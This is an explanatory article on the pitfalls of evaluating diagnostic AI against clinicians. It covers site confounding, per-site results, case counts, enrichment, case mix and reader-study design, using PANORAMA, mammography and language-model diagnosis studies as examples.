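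If all the cancer scans come from one hospital and all the healthy scans from another, a model can get a perfect score by recognizing the hospital. Scanner settings, image borders or labels may be enough to identify it.

Including a few cases and non-cases from both hospitals does not stop a model from scoring well by recognizing the hospital. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 people with cancer and 10 without, and hospital B supplies 10 with cancer and 90 without. A model that uses only the hospital to make its prediction, flagging everyone from hospital A and no one from hospital B, has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90%, and a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Within each hospital, it gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

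Evaluators should include people with and without the disease from every site, in similar proportions where possible, and calculate the AUROC within each site. They cannot do this at a site that supplies only one group. For example, REDMOD's external cohorts contained only people without pancreatic cancer, so evaluators could use them to measure its specificity but not its sensitivity.

The same problem can arise within a single hospital system if sicker patients go to different scanners. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Testing on external data can reveal that a model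 relies on a cue peculiar to one hospital, but not that it relies on a cue that works the same way at every hospital.

### Results for each site

The Swiss mammography study shows how a pooled figure can hide a failure. The table gives the study's results when the same threshold is used for all the machines. The radiologists' figures are for ordinary double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

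| Machine | Cancers | Found by radiologists | Flagged by AI | AI sensitivity | AI specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 62 | 67 | 90.5% | 76.9% |
| Philips | 35 | 33 | 23 | 65.7% | 95.4% |
| GE | 21 | 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 77.6% |
| All | 130 | 115 | 109 | 83.8% | 81.8% |

The pooled sensitivity of 83.8% does not reflect the AI's performance on any of the machines. The AI missed about a third of the cancers on Philips mammograms and about a tenth on the others. If only 5% of the cancers had come from Philips machines, instead of 27%, the pooled sensitivity would have been about 89%, and the failure would have been even harder to notice.

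The comparison with radiologists also depends on the mammography machine. The AI flagged more cancers than the radiologists found on Siemens mammograms, though with many more false alarms. It flagged far fewer cancers than they found on Philips mammograms. Follow-up lasted only a year, which favors the radiologists but cannot explain why the AI did so much worse on Philips mammograms.

This is partly because the AI gave Philips mammograms lower scores. Their median score was 3 out of 100, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE, so fewer of them reached the common threshold. Lowering the threshold for Philips alone raised sensitivity to 77.1% and reduced specificity to 92.0%, but the AI still missed 8 of 35 cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that the training data included too few Philips images. The vendor had nevertheless licensed the program for all three machines.

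Bao and colleagues found a similar spread in a model that predicts death in hospital. Its pooled AUROC across 12 Chinese hospitals was 0.925, but its AUROC at the worst hospital was 0.866. Few researchers look for such differences. In the review by Whittle and colleagues, 31 of the 89 external tests used grouped data, such as patients from different centers, and none examined whether performance differed between centers or subgroups.

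### How many true cases a test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of people who have the disease, and the number of healthy people makes no difference to it. If the sensitivity is *p* and the test contains *n* true cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true sensitivity. For a measured sensitivity of 80%, the results are:

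| True cases | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% to 82% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. The same formula works for specificity, with *n* as the number of people without the disease.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller group, which is usually the people with the disease. That is enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not to establish that a model with a measured sensitivity of 80% beats a fixed benchmark of 75%, since the interval for 200 cases extends below 75%. Per-site results need enough cases at each site. The Swiss study was weak in this respect, because with only 35 cancers, the interval for Philips machines ran from 48% to 81%. Even so, the gap between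 Philips and the other machines is too large to attribute easily to chance.

The simple formula is unreliable when there are few cases and the sensitivity is high. For the 21 cancers on GE machines, it gives an upper limit of 103%. Blum and colleagues used an exact method, which gave an interval of 70% to 99%.

The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Ten images of one tumor contain less information than one image each of ten tumors. Gabbualoy and colleagues faced a related problem because they trained each model three times and ran all three copies on the same images, so 714 American images produced 2,142 predictions. When they recalculated the intervals by resampling whole patients, the intervals typically widened by 0.01 to 0.04 in AUROC.

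Only one of the 89 external tests that Whittle and colleagues examined reported a calculation of how many cases it needed, and only 52 gave intervals for their performance figures.

### Enrichment

Cancer is so rare in screening that collecting 200 cases would take about 35,000 mammograms at the Swiss rate of 5.7 cancers per 1,000. Researchers often save work by enriching the test set, which means including a higher proportion of people with the disease than a clinic would see.

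Enrichment does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUROC if the people with the disease and the people without it are each a random sample of those the clinic would see. Suppose Blum and colleagues had kept all 130 cancers but only 1,000 of the 22,543 mammograms without cancer, chosen at random. The AI would still have flagged 109 of the 130 cancers, along with about 182 of the 1,000 mammograms without cancer. Its specificity would have been about 82%, the same as in the full set.

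The positive predictive value, however, would be much too high. In the enriched set, 109 of 291 flagged women (37%) would have cancer, compared with 109 of about 4,200 (2.6%) in the full set. Researchers can correct for this by counting each sampled healthy woman 22.5 times, provided they know how they drew the sample. Overall accuracy needs the same correction, as does any comparison between a model's predicted risks and the share of people who turn out to have the disease.

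Weighting cannot correct for a sample that was not random. Sensitivity will be too high if researchers choose obvious cancers, and specificity will be too high if they choose unusually clean scans as non-cases. Suleman and colleagues rated the neck-fracture study at high risk of bias because it had selected 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. The study's 70% specificity is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%, because it is based on only 50 non-cases.

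Enrichment may also make the experts more accurate than they are at work, as it did in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. The model would then be held to a higher standard than the experts meet in daily practice.

### How case mix decides the headline

How good a model looks can depend on which patients it is tested on, even when the test has correct answers and plenty of cases. *External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk* (Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that estimates the risk that a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is cancer. The developers had trained it on data from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study. The external data came from Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials and included 4,146 participants, with 180 cancerous and 7,614 benign nodules.

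The study compared the model with the PanCan model, a risk formula based on facts about the patient and the nodule, including its size. The results therefore don't show whether the model outperforms radiologists. The AUROCs below cover cancers diagnosed at any time during the screening trials.

| Nodules in the test | AI model | PanCan formula |
|---|---|---|
| All nodules | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Nodules of 5 to 15 mm | 0.90 | 0.86 |
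| Cancers matched in size to benign nodules | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Large nodules are more likely to be cancer, so size alone correctly ranks many of the cancer-benign pairs that AUROC is calculated from. Matching each cancer with two benign nodules of similar size removes this advantage. Both methods then do worse, but the formula's performance drops more because it depends more on size.

The 0.94 measures how well the model ranks nodules in a screening population, and the 0.79 measures how well it distinguishes nodules that cannot be separated by size. None of the three rows is the model's true performance. A developer could advertise the high score in the top row, where the model's lead over the formula is too small to distinguish from chance, or the large lead in the bottom row.

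For the 5 to 15 mm nodules, Antonissen and colleagues also report that the model classified 68.1% of benign nodules as low risk, compared with 47.4% for the formula, without missing any cancer diagnosed within a year. Setting a threshold that just avoids missing a cancer in a test set requires already knowing which nodules are cancer, so a threshold fixed in advance might miss some.

Differences in case mix also make a drop in performance on external data hard to interpret. Any model separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well when the patients are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the external patients being more alike.

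Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose that evaluators first decide which population the model is for, then measure how closely each external patient resembles the patients in the development data. They tried this on Dutch models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure. In several tests, the model did poorly overall but as well as it had internally for some groups of patients. In others, its overall performance was acceptable but it did poorly for particular groups. Patients unlike those in the training data matter less if the model will stay at its original hospital than if it will be used at the new one, where it has to work for them too.

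### One external test or repeated local tests

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They cite a model for predicting death from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range at a new site was 0.63 to 0.87. They also question journals' demands for one external test with every new model, since researchers may report only a setting where their model did well. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) adds that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for use.

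Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *All models are local*, arguing that hospitals should replace external validation with recurring validation on their own patients. In the *Nature Medicine* version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), they object that external validation has effectively become the final test before use, because researchers rarely go on to study how useful a model is in practice.

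Defenders of external testing accept much of this. *From bedside to bench* (2026) agrees that no tool is ever fully validated and that testing must continue as patients and care change, but it calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the site that developed it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) argues for matching the test to the intended use. A hospital that builds a model for itself may need only local tests on later patients, while a model for many hospitals needs tests across institutions.

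Small sample sizes are a strong reason not to rely on local tests alone. In two years, the Swiss program recorded 21 cancers among women screened on GE machines. A test with that many cancers could reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a loss of ten percentage points. Collecting 200 cancers at that rate would take 19 years, and the software would have changed long before then. Tests at many sites can provide enough cases and show how much accuracy varies before another hospital adopts the model. That hospital still has to check the model on its own machines, because even a very large study of Siemens and GE mammograms would not have revealed the problem with Philips machines.

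## Comparing the model with experts on the same cases

Researchers need a reader study to find out whether a model is more accurate than experts. In a reader study, the model and the experts judge the same cases, and researchers score both against the same reference standard. If the model read scans from one hospital and the radiologists read scans from another, their accuracy might differ only because one hospital saw larger tumors. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a 2021 tool for judging such comparisons. Reviewers use it to check whether the model and the experts judged the same cases, or cases divided between them at random, and whether each worked without knowing the other's answers.

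PANORAMA, the largest reader study of pancreatic cancer to date, compared an AI system with 68 radiologists at finding the disease on CT scans. Its design avoids several, but not all, of the common faults in such comparisons.

### The design of PANORAMA

*AI detecting early pancreatic cancer from CT scan* (2026), a physician's detailed blog post, describes a study in which 432 people from 46 countries submitted 258 algorithms to an open competition. The training data came from 2,224 patients. The organizers combined the three best algorithms into one system and ran it on scans from 1,130 other patients at five hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. The developers never had access to these scans. Of these patients, 406 had pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the deadliest form of pancreatic cancer. The system's AUROC was 0.92.

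The radiologists read scans from 391 of these patients, 144 of whom had the cancer. The radiologists came from 40 centers in 12 countries and had a median of nine years' experience. The organizers randomly divided the scans and readers into four blocks of about 98 scans and 17 readers, and each radiologist read only the scans in their block. This took about 6,600 readings, compared with about 26,600 if every radiologist had read every scan.

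Each radiologist gave each scan a likelihood of cancer from 0 to 100 and a suspicion grade from 0 (no abnormality) to 5 (very high suspicion). For grades of 2 or higher, they also had to mark the suspicious spot. Because the radiologists gave scores rather than just a yes or no, the researchers could also calculate an AUROC for them. It was 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the AI on the same 391 scans.

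### Familiar hospitals and selected winners

At least two of the five test hospitals had also supplied training scans. *The PANORAMA Challenge* (Alves and Schuurmans, 2024) lists Radboud University Medical Center and University Medical Center Groningen as sources of the training data. Both also appear among the five test hospitals on the PANORAMA challenge's *Data Splits* page, which describes the hidden test cohort as a mix of "unseen cases from seen centers" and cases from a new center. Hunsaker and colleagues call the test data completely independent of the training data. The test patients were different, but some came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so only part of the cohort is an external test set. The study's abstract gives a single AUROC for all five hospitals, which could hide lower accuracy at the new ones.

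The organizers also planned to use the hidden test cohort both to rank the competitors' final algorithms and to test the study's hypotheses. The headline result is likely to be somewhat too high, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

Luck in choosing the winners probably explains little of the four-point lead over radiologists. *AI-assisted Early Detection of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma on Contrast-enhanced CT* (Liu, Gao and Grbic, 2025) describes the winning algorithm, which had an AUROC of 0.926 on 957 test cases. The organizers' own baseline algorithm, which nobody had picked for its test score, reached 0.922 on the same cases.

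### Readers and cases are both samples

If someone repeated PANORAMA with other patients or other radiologists, the result would be a little different. Since the claim is about radiologists in general, not just the 68 who volunteered, the analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of both patients and radiologists. Statisticians call this a multi-reader multi-case analysis.

Radiologists can differ a great deal on the same cases. In *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of MRI scans of pancreatic cysts, three abdominal radiologists each read the same 629 cases. They found 64%, 32% and 42% of the high-risk cysts, with specificities of 90%, 97% and 95%. An AI model found 57%, with a specificity of 88.5%. The first radiologist beat the model on both measures, while the other two found far fewer high-risk cysts but raised fewer false alarms, so a study with only one of these radiologists would have reached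 a different result depending on which one it recruited. *Cyst-X* sensibly concludes that the comparison does not establish that the model is better overall.

A simplified formula shows how the number of readers matters. Suppose *c* is the standard error of the model's lead that comes from the choice of cases, *s* is the standard deviation of the radiologists' true AUROCs, and *R* is the number of radiologists. The standard error of the lead is then about √(*c*² + *s*²/*R*). The full methods also allow for particular radiologists finding particular cases hard. If the model leads by 0.05, *c* is 0.015 and *s* is 0.06, the results are:

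| Sources of chance counted | Standard error | 95% interval for the model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases only | 0.015 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Cases and 4 radiologists | 0.034 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Cases and 68 radiologists | 0.017 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

With four radiologists, an analysis that accounted only for variation among cases would show a clear lead for the model, even though the true lead could easily be zero. Collecting more scans would not solve this, because the choice of four radiologists would leave a standard error of 0.03 even with unlimited cases. REDMOD's developers compared their model with only two radiologists.

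Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, found this problem in a well-known study of CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. CheXNet's developers had reported that it performed significantly better than four radiologists on a test set with about 60 cases of pneumonia. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer took the number of radiologists into account and estimated the radiologists' AUROC at 0.73, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the model's AUROC of 0.77.

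### The margin and the order of the tests

PANORAMA's main hypothesis was that the AI was non-inferior to the radiologists, meaning that its AUROC was no more than a fixed margin of 0.05 below theirs. The radiologists' AUROC was 0.88, so an AI with an AUROC of 0.83 would be within the margin.

Researchers calculate a 95% interval for the AI's AUROC minus the radiologists'. The AI passes if the whole interval lies above the margin of −0.05. Showing superiority requires the whole interval to lie above zero.

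A study can show non-inferiority without showing superiority. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* compared a short MRI examination read with AI assistance to a longer examination read without it. The AUROC was 0.03 higher for the AI-assisted reading, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.08. The AI-assisted reading was non-inferior because the whole interval was above the margin of −0.05, but the study could not show that it was superior because the interval included zero.

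A model can do worse than experts and still be called non-inferior if the study accepts a large enough difference, known as the margin. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, the AI's AUROC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.95. The paper reports that the AI was non-inferior because it set the margin at 10%. Accepting some loss of accuracy can be reasonable if the AI is faster or cheaper, or works where no radiologist is available. But readers need to know the margin to tell how much worse a "non-inferior" AI could be.

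PANORAMA's AI passed both tests. The separate intervals, 0.89 to 0.94 for the AI and 0.85 to 0.91 for the radiologists, overlap, but this is compatible with superiority. Both intervals partly reflect chance in which scans the study included, and much of that chance cancels out when the AI and the radiologists are compared on the same scans. The reported p-value for superiority was 0.001, so a lead this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. With a lead of about 0.04, that p-value implies an interval for the difference of roughly 0.02 to 0.06.

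The researchers decided in advance to test for superiority only if the AI first proved non-inferior. This order lets a study test both hypotheses without raising its overall risk of a false claim. If the AI is worse than the margin allows, a false claim is possible only if it passes the first test by chance. If it is within the margin but no better than radiologists, the non-inferiority claim is true, and only the superiority claim can be false.

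Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one that the model will pass. The lower end of the interval in the MRI study was −0.03, so the model passes with a margin of 0.05 but fails with a margin of 0.02.

### Comparing at the same sensitivity or specificity

The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. Comparing a model and radiologists at one threshold each is more practical, but the result can be hard to interpret if one misses more cancers and the other raises more false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, radiologists found more of the cancers (sensitivity of 96.0%, against 91.3% for the AI) but raised more false alarms (specificity of 20.9%, against 37.2%). Their AUROCs did not differ significantly, so the AI may just have been using a higher threshold.

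Researchers can move the model's threshold until it matches the experts on either false alarms or cases found, and then compare them on the other. PANORAMA's scans came from 144 patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma and 247 without it. If a suspicion grade of 2 or higher counts as a flag, the radiologists on average found 123 of the cancers and flagged 65 of the patients without it. Lowering the AI's threshold until it also gives 65 false alarms lets it find 131 cancers, eight more than the radiologists. Raising the threshold until it finds only 123 cancers reduces its false alarms to 48, 17 fewer than the radiologists.

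| Grade that counts as a flag | Held equal | Radiologists | AI | Reduction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | Sensitivity, 96.1% | 138 false alarms | 85 false alarms | 38% |
| 2 or higher | Specificity, 73.8% | 21 missed cancers | 13 missed cancers | 38% |
| 2 or higher | Sensitivity, 85.6% | 65 false alarms | 48 false alarms | 26% |

These counts appear in both the physician's blog post and OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*. Two different reductions happen to be 38%, and news reports have mixed them up. ecancer's *Diagnostics for pancreatic cancer improve with the help of AI* reported 38% fewer false positives, which is right for the lowest threshold. OncoDaily's *PANORAMA Study* said that the AI detected 38% more cancers at the same specificity, but the AI actually missed 38% fewer and detected 6.5% more (131 instead of 123).

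For false alarms, the 26% figure is a better guide to practice than the 38%. Counting grade 1, "very low suspicion", as a flag would flag more than half of the people without the cancer, which no radiology department could do. A cutoff at grade 2 is closer to routine practice, according to OncoDaily. *AI detecting early pancreatic cancer from CT scan* reports that the AI's advantage was smaller still with cutoffs at higher grades.

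The matched thresholds depend on how the radiologists did on these scans, so a hospital that sets its threshold in advance may not get the same advantage.

### The averaging error

Matching requires a single sensitivity and specificity for the experts. Averaging each measure across all the readers makes the experts look worse than they are.

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled but use different thresholds. Both are on a curve where sensitivity is the square root of the false-alarm rate. One flags 4% of healthy people and 20% of those with cancer, since √0.04 = 0.20. The other flags 64% of healthy people and 80% of those with cancer. Their average false-alarm rate is 34% and their average sensitivity is 50%.

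A model with exactly the same skill would be on the same curve. At a false-alarm rate of 34%, its sensitivity would be √0.34, or 58%. It would seem to find eight more of every 100 cancers than the "average radiologist", although it is no better than either radiologist. This error occurs because the curve bulges upward, so the midpoint of a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. The error grows as the readers' thresholds move further apart.

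*Empirical Likelihood Based Summary ROC Curve for Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Studies* (2018) warns about the same error in research that combines several studies of a medical test. Researchers in that field usually correct it by fitting a summary curve through all the points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied this method to reader studies, including a famous comparison of how well an AI model and 22 dermatologists recognized skin cancer. The dermatologists' average point was below the model's curve, which made the model look better, but only four of the 22 were worse than that average point. The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model.

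That removes much of the evidence that the model was better, but it does not prove that the dermatologists were better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read the dermatologists' results off a published graph, and the area under a summary curve depends on its assumed shape wherever there are no readers' points. The error is common. A review they cite found such averages, or measures calculated from them, in at least 70% of publications comparing AI with people.

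PANORAMA's main result avoids this error because it compares AUROCs. The figures at matched thresholds probably contain it, since they start from the radiologists' average sensitivity and specificity at each grade. If some of the 68 radiologists gave a grade of 2 more readily than others, these averages understate their skill, and the reductions of 38% and 26% are somewhat too large.

Comparing AUROCs can also be unfair to people. If a radiologist answers only yes or no, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, those answers give a single point on the graph. Joining it to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.80. A model whose curve passes through the same point would typically have an AUROC of about 0.88, because its curve lies above those lines on both sides of the point. Asking radiologists for scores from 0 to 100 reduces this problem if they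 use the whole scale. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that such scales are artificial, because radiologists at work usually report that something is there or isn't.

### Which experts the model has to beat

A model that beats the average radiologist may still be worse than many radiologists. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* claims only that the AI did better than radiologists "on average". If the true AUROCs of the study's 68 radiologists varied around 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04, about 11 of them would be better than the AI.

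The top score in a reader study is partly luck, so comparing a model with the top scorer is not a reliable way to test it against the best radiologists. Each PANORAMA radiologist read about 36 scans with cancer and 62 without, which gives an individual AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. Even if all 68 radiologists were equally good, the top scorer could easily have reached 0.95. Researchers would have to identify the best radiologists on one set of scans and compare them with the model on another.

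For a hospital, the most useful comparison is with whoever would otherwise read the scan. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model*, tested a model that judges whether lung nodules are cancerous. Its AUROC was 0.954, compared with an average of 0.667 for 12 radiologists with one to five years' experience. The radiologists' individual AUROCs ranged from 0.533, hardly better than guessing, to 0.773. This comparison is relevant to a hospital where junior radiologists judge such nodules alone, but it is weak evidence that the model would outperform a specialist.

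PANORAMA may have the opposite problem. The challenge's *Reader Study* page invited radiologists who routinely read abdominal CT scans, but Hunsaker and colleagues think such an AI would be most useful in community hospitals and emergency departments, which may have no abdominal specialists. The AI's lead over the radiologists who work there could be larger than its lead over the 68 in the study.

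In breast screening programs with double reading, the model has to beat two radiologists and an arbitrator working together. Suppose each radiologist finds 80% of cancers. If their misses are independent, at least one of them finds 96%. If they share half of their misses, at least one finds 90%. A model that finds 85% would beat either radiologist but could lose to the pair. The pair also raises more false alarms than one radiologist, and arbitration dismisses some of these, along with a few real cancers.

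### What changes when experts are in a study

PANORAMA's radiologists worked without the patient's history, earlier scans, laboratory results or advice from colleagues. The winning algorithm also used only the scan, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding the patient's age, sex and history to improve it. The comparison is a fair test of whether the algorithm or the radiologists read a single scan better. But a hospital considering buying the AI would want to compare it with radiologists who have all their usual information.

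Two prostate studies hint at how much the conditions of a comparison could affect its result. PI-CAI was a similar competition and reader study for prostate MRI. According to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, its best AI had an AUROC of 0.91 under controlled conditions, compared with 0.86 for the radiologists. The AI in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* also had an AUROC of 0.91, but the radiologists' original reports, written with the support of a team from several specialties, had an AUROC of 0.95.

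The AI outperformed the radiologists in one comparison, and the radiologists scored higher in the other, even though the two AIs had the same AUROC. Working conditions may explain the difference, but the patients and AI systems also differed. The second study also assumed that patients with a negative MRI and no biopsy did not have cancer, which favors the radiologists.

Other features of a reader study can make experts perform better than they do at work. PANORAMA's readers knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer, and 37% of their scans showed it. At work, a radiologist may come across a small pancreatic tumor on a scan ordered for another reason. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far fewer breast cancers when cancer was common, and the same may be true of pancreatic cancer.

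Radiologists' decisions in a study also don't affect patients. No one is sent for a biopsy after a false alarm or harmed by a missed cancer, so some readers may become careless and others may flag too much. Because some of these study conditions hurt the radiologists' performance and others help it, PANORAMA cannot show whether its AI would have a larger or smaller lead in daily work.

The high share of cancers in the study also makes the AI's flags look more reliable than they would be in screening. Hunsaker and colleagues put the prevalence of pancreatic cancer at about 1.6% in people under surveillance because of family history, and at up to 7.3% in carriers of one high-risk mutation. At the threshold with the best balance in the reader study, the AI had a sensitivity of 85.4% and specificity of 84.6%. Among 1,000 people with a family history, it would flag about 13 of the 16 with cancer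 and about 152 people without it, for a positive predictive value of 8%, compared with about 76% in the study.

Hunsaker and colleagues expect the specificity to fall as well. But it could rise instead, because many of PANORAMA's patients without the cancer were harder to judge than healthy people would be. In a quarter of them, doctors had ruled out the cancer with a tissue sample, typically because the pancreas contained a cyst or some other lesion. OncoDaily describes five false positives that the researchers reviewed afterward. All five patients had serious disease in or near the pancreas, and three had other cancers. A doctor would have wanted to know about these diseases, but the study counted all five cases as errors.

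### Few early tumors

Pancreatic cancer is rarely curable by the time doctors find it, so the main hope for AI is to find it earlier. PANORAMA is weak evidence that it can, because only 6% of the tumors were at stage T1, the earliest stage, meaning they were no more than 2 cm across and confined to the pancreas. The median size was about 3 cm. The cancer had already spread to other organs in 31% of patients, and only 13% had tumors that surgeons could readily remove.

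If the 144 cancers in the reader study had the same mix of stages, about nine were at stage T1, so finding one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity for T1 cancers by about 11 percentage points. Hunsaker and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI found only 63% to 80% of tumors smaller than 2 cm. PANORAMA's researchers acknowledge the gap. Radiology Business' *AI spots more pancreatic cancer than radiologists* quotes them calling for tests on scans taken before diagnosis and for fewer false positives.

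Another criticism is that the AI gets credit for a correct answer even if it found the wrong spot. PANORAMA required every algorithm to produce a map of suspicious areas, but Hunsaker and colleagues point out that neither the paper nor its appendix evaluates these maps. They want to know whether the AI locates the tumor itself or relies on indirect signs, such as a widened duct.

The competition did score the maps, and Liu and colleagues report an average precision of 0.72 for the winning algorithm. Average precision is the share of marked spots that were real tumors, averaged over a range of thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The algorithm was therefore locating many of the tumors, but the score covers only one of the three algorithms in the final system and is not a comparison with the spots that radiologists marked.

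### Publishing the plan and reporting the study

The more things a study measures, the more likely it is to find something in the model's favor by chance. If researchers test ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, main measure and planned analysis before they have results, so that others can check whether they changed anything afterward.

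Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues published *The PANORAMA Study Protocol* in January 2024, almost two years before the results. Thirteen outside experts and a patient representative had advised on the plan. The reader study's recruitment page mentioned more than 40 readers and 400 cases, and the finished study had 68 readers and 391 cases. Those changes are harmless, but a new main measure or a wider margin would not have been. Because the plan was public, anyone could easily have spotted either one.

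A useful plan for a reader study also specifies the model version, how to choose cases and readers, and what information readers will receive, because each of these can change whether the model or the experts perform better.

Readers need enough detail to judge a study. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that a paper on a diagnostic AI's accuracy should report. The list has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI and four revised from an older guideline for diagnostic tests, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study that mapped its own plan onto the list. Among other things, a paper has to state what the AI is for, how it would fit into doctors' work, and which hypotheses the study tested.

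*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* cautions that the list's length may put researchers off, that it lacks detailed instructions, and that it will help only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. The list also guides how studies are reported, not how they are designed, so a study with two radiologists and an overly generous margin could follow every item as long as the paper reported both.

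## Testing language models against physicians

A model that reads scans gives a score, which a computer can check against a biopsy result. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes its diagnosis or treatment plan in words, so somebody has to judge whether the answer is correct. The test cases may also have been in the enormous body of text the model trained on. Because the model works with text, researchers also have to present each patient as a written record or a simulated conversation.

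In each of four studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026, language models did better than physicians on at least one main measure.

### Turning a patient into text

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, stayed closest to ordinary hospital data. They used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They took the text of each record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency physician's examination; and admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 model and two internal medicine physicians each read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table shows how many of the 76 lists included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

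| Text available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency physician's examination | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. A critic of the study, allenlimd, concludes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the AI's advantage is largest when information is scarce and shrinks as it accumulates. Another possible explanation is that, at admission, the AI and the physicians could all read what the treating doctors thought was wrong, which would bring their scores closer. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), lists the treating doctors' assessment and plan among the material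 the researchers had copied from each record by that point.

Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, told NPR that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". But he doubted it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that nobody analyzed whether the model made more mistakes with some groups of patients, such as older people or those who don't speak English. With 76 patients, such an analysis could have found only very large differences.

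In practice, physicians choose what to ask and which tests to order instead of receiving a finished record. MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system tested on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, does the same. In the 2025 version of that study, a language model called the gatekeeper answered from the case file and made up a plausible result when asked for a test the patient had never had. Nori and colleagues designed it this way because the reply "not available" had given participants a clue about which tests the patient's real doctors thought worth ordering. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight, and decided that none gave away the diagnosis, but the invented results were still only guesses at what the tests would have shown.

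The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, used OpenAI's newer GPT-5 model and added 325 emergency records to the 304 journal cases. MAI-DxO got 83.2% of the journal cases right, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

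MIRA, a system from TUD Dresden and Heidelberg University, works inside a simulated hospital record system where it can question the patient, order tests and prescribe drugs. A second AI plays the patient, using only information from a real medical record. On 311 emergency cases, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and residents, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The developers acknowledge that their simulated patient may give tidier answers than real emergency patients do. They also report that MIRA's care recommendations departed from best practice for a small share of patients.

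Google's AMIE manages a patient's treatment over several visits. Actors played the patients in 100 cases, which AMIE and a group of 21 primary care physicians handled separately by text chat. Reviewers judged AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%. The Decoder reports that AMIE only matched the physicians on the choice of treatment.

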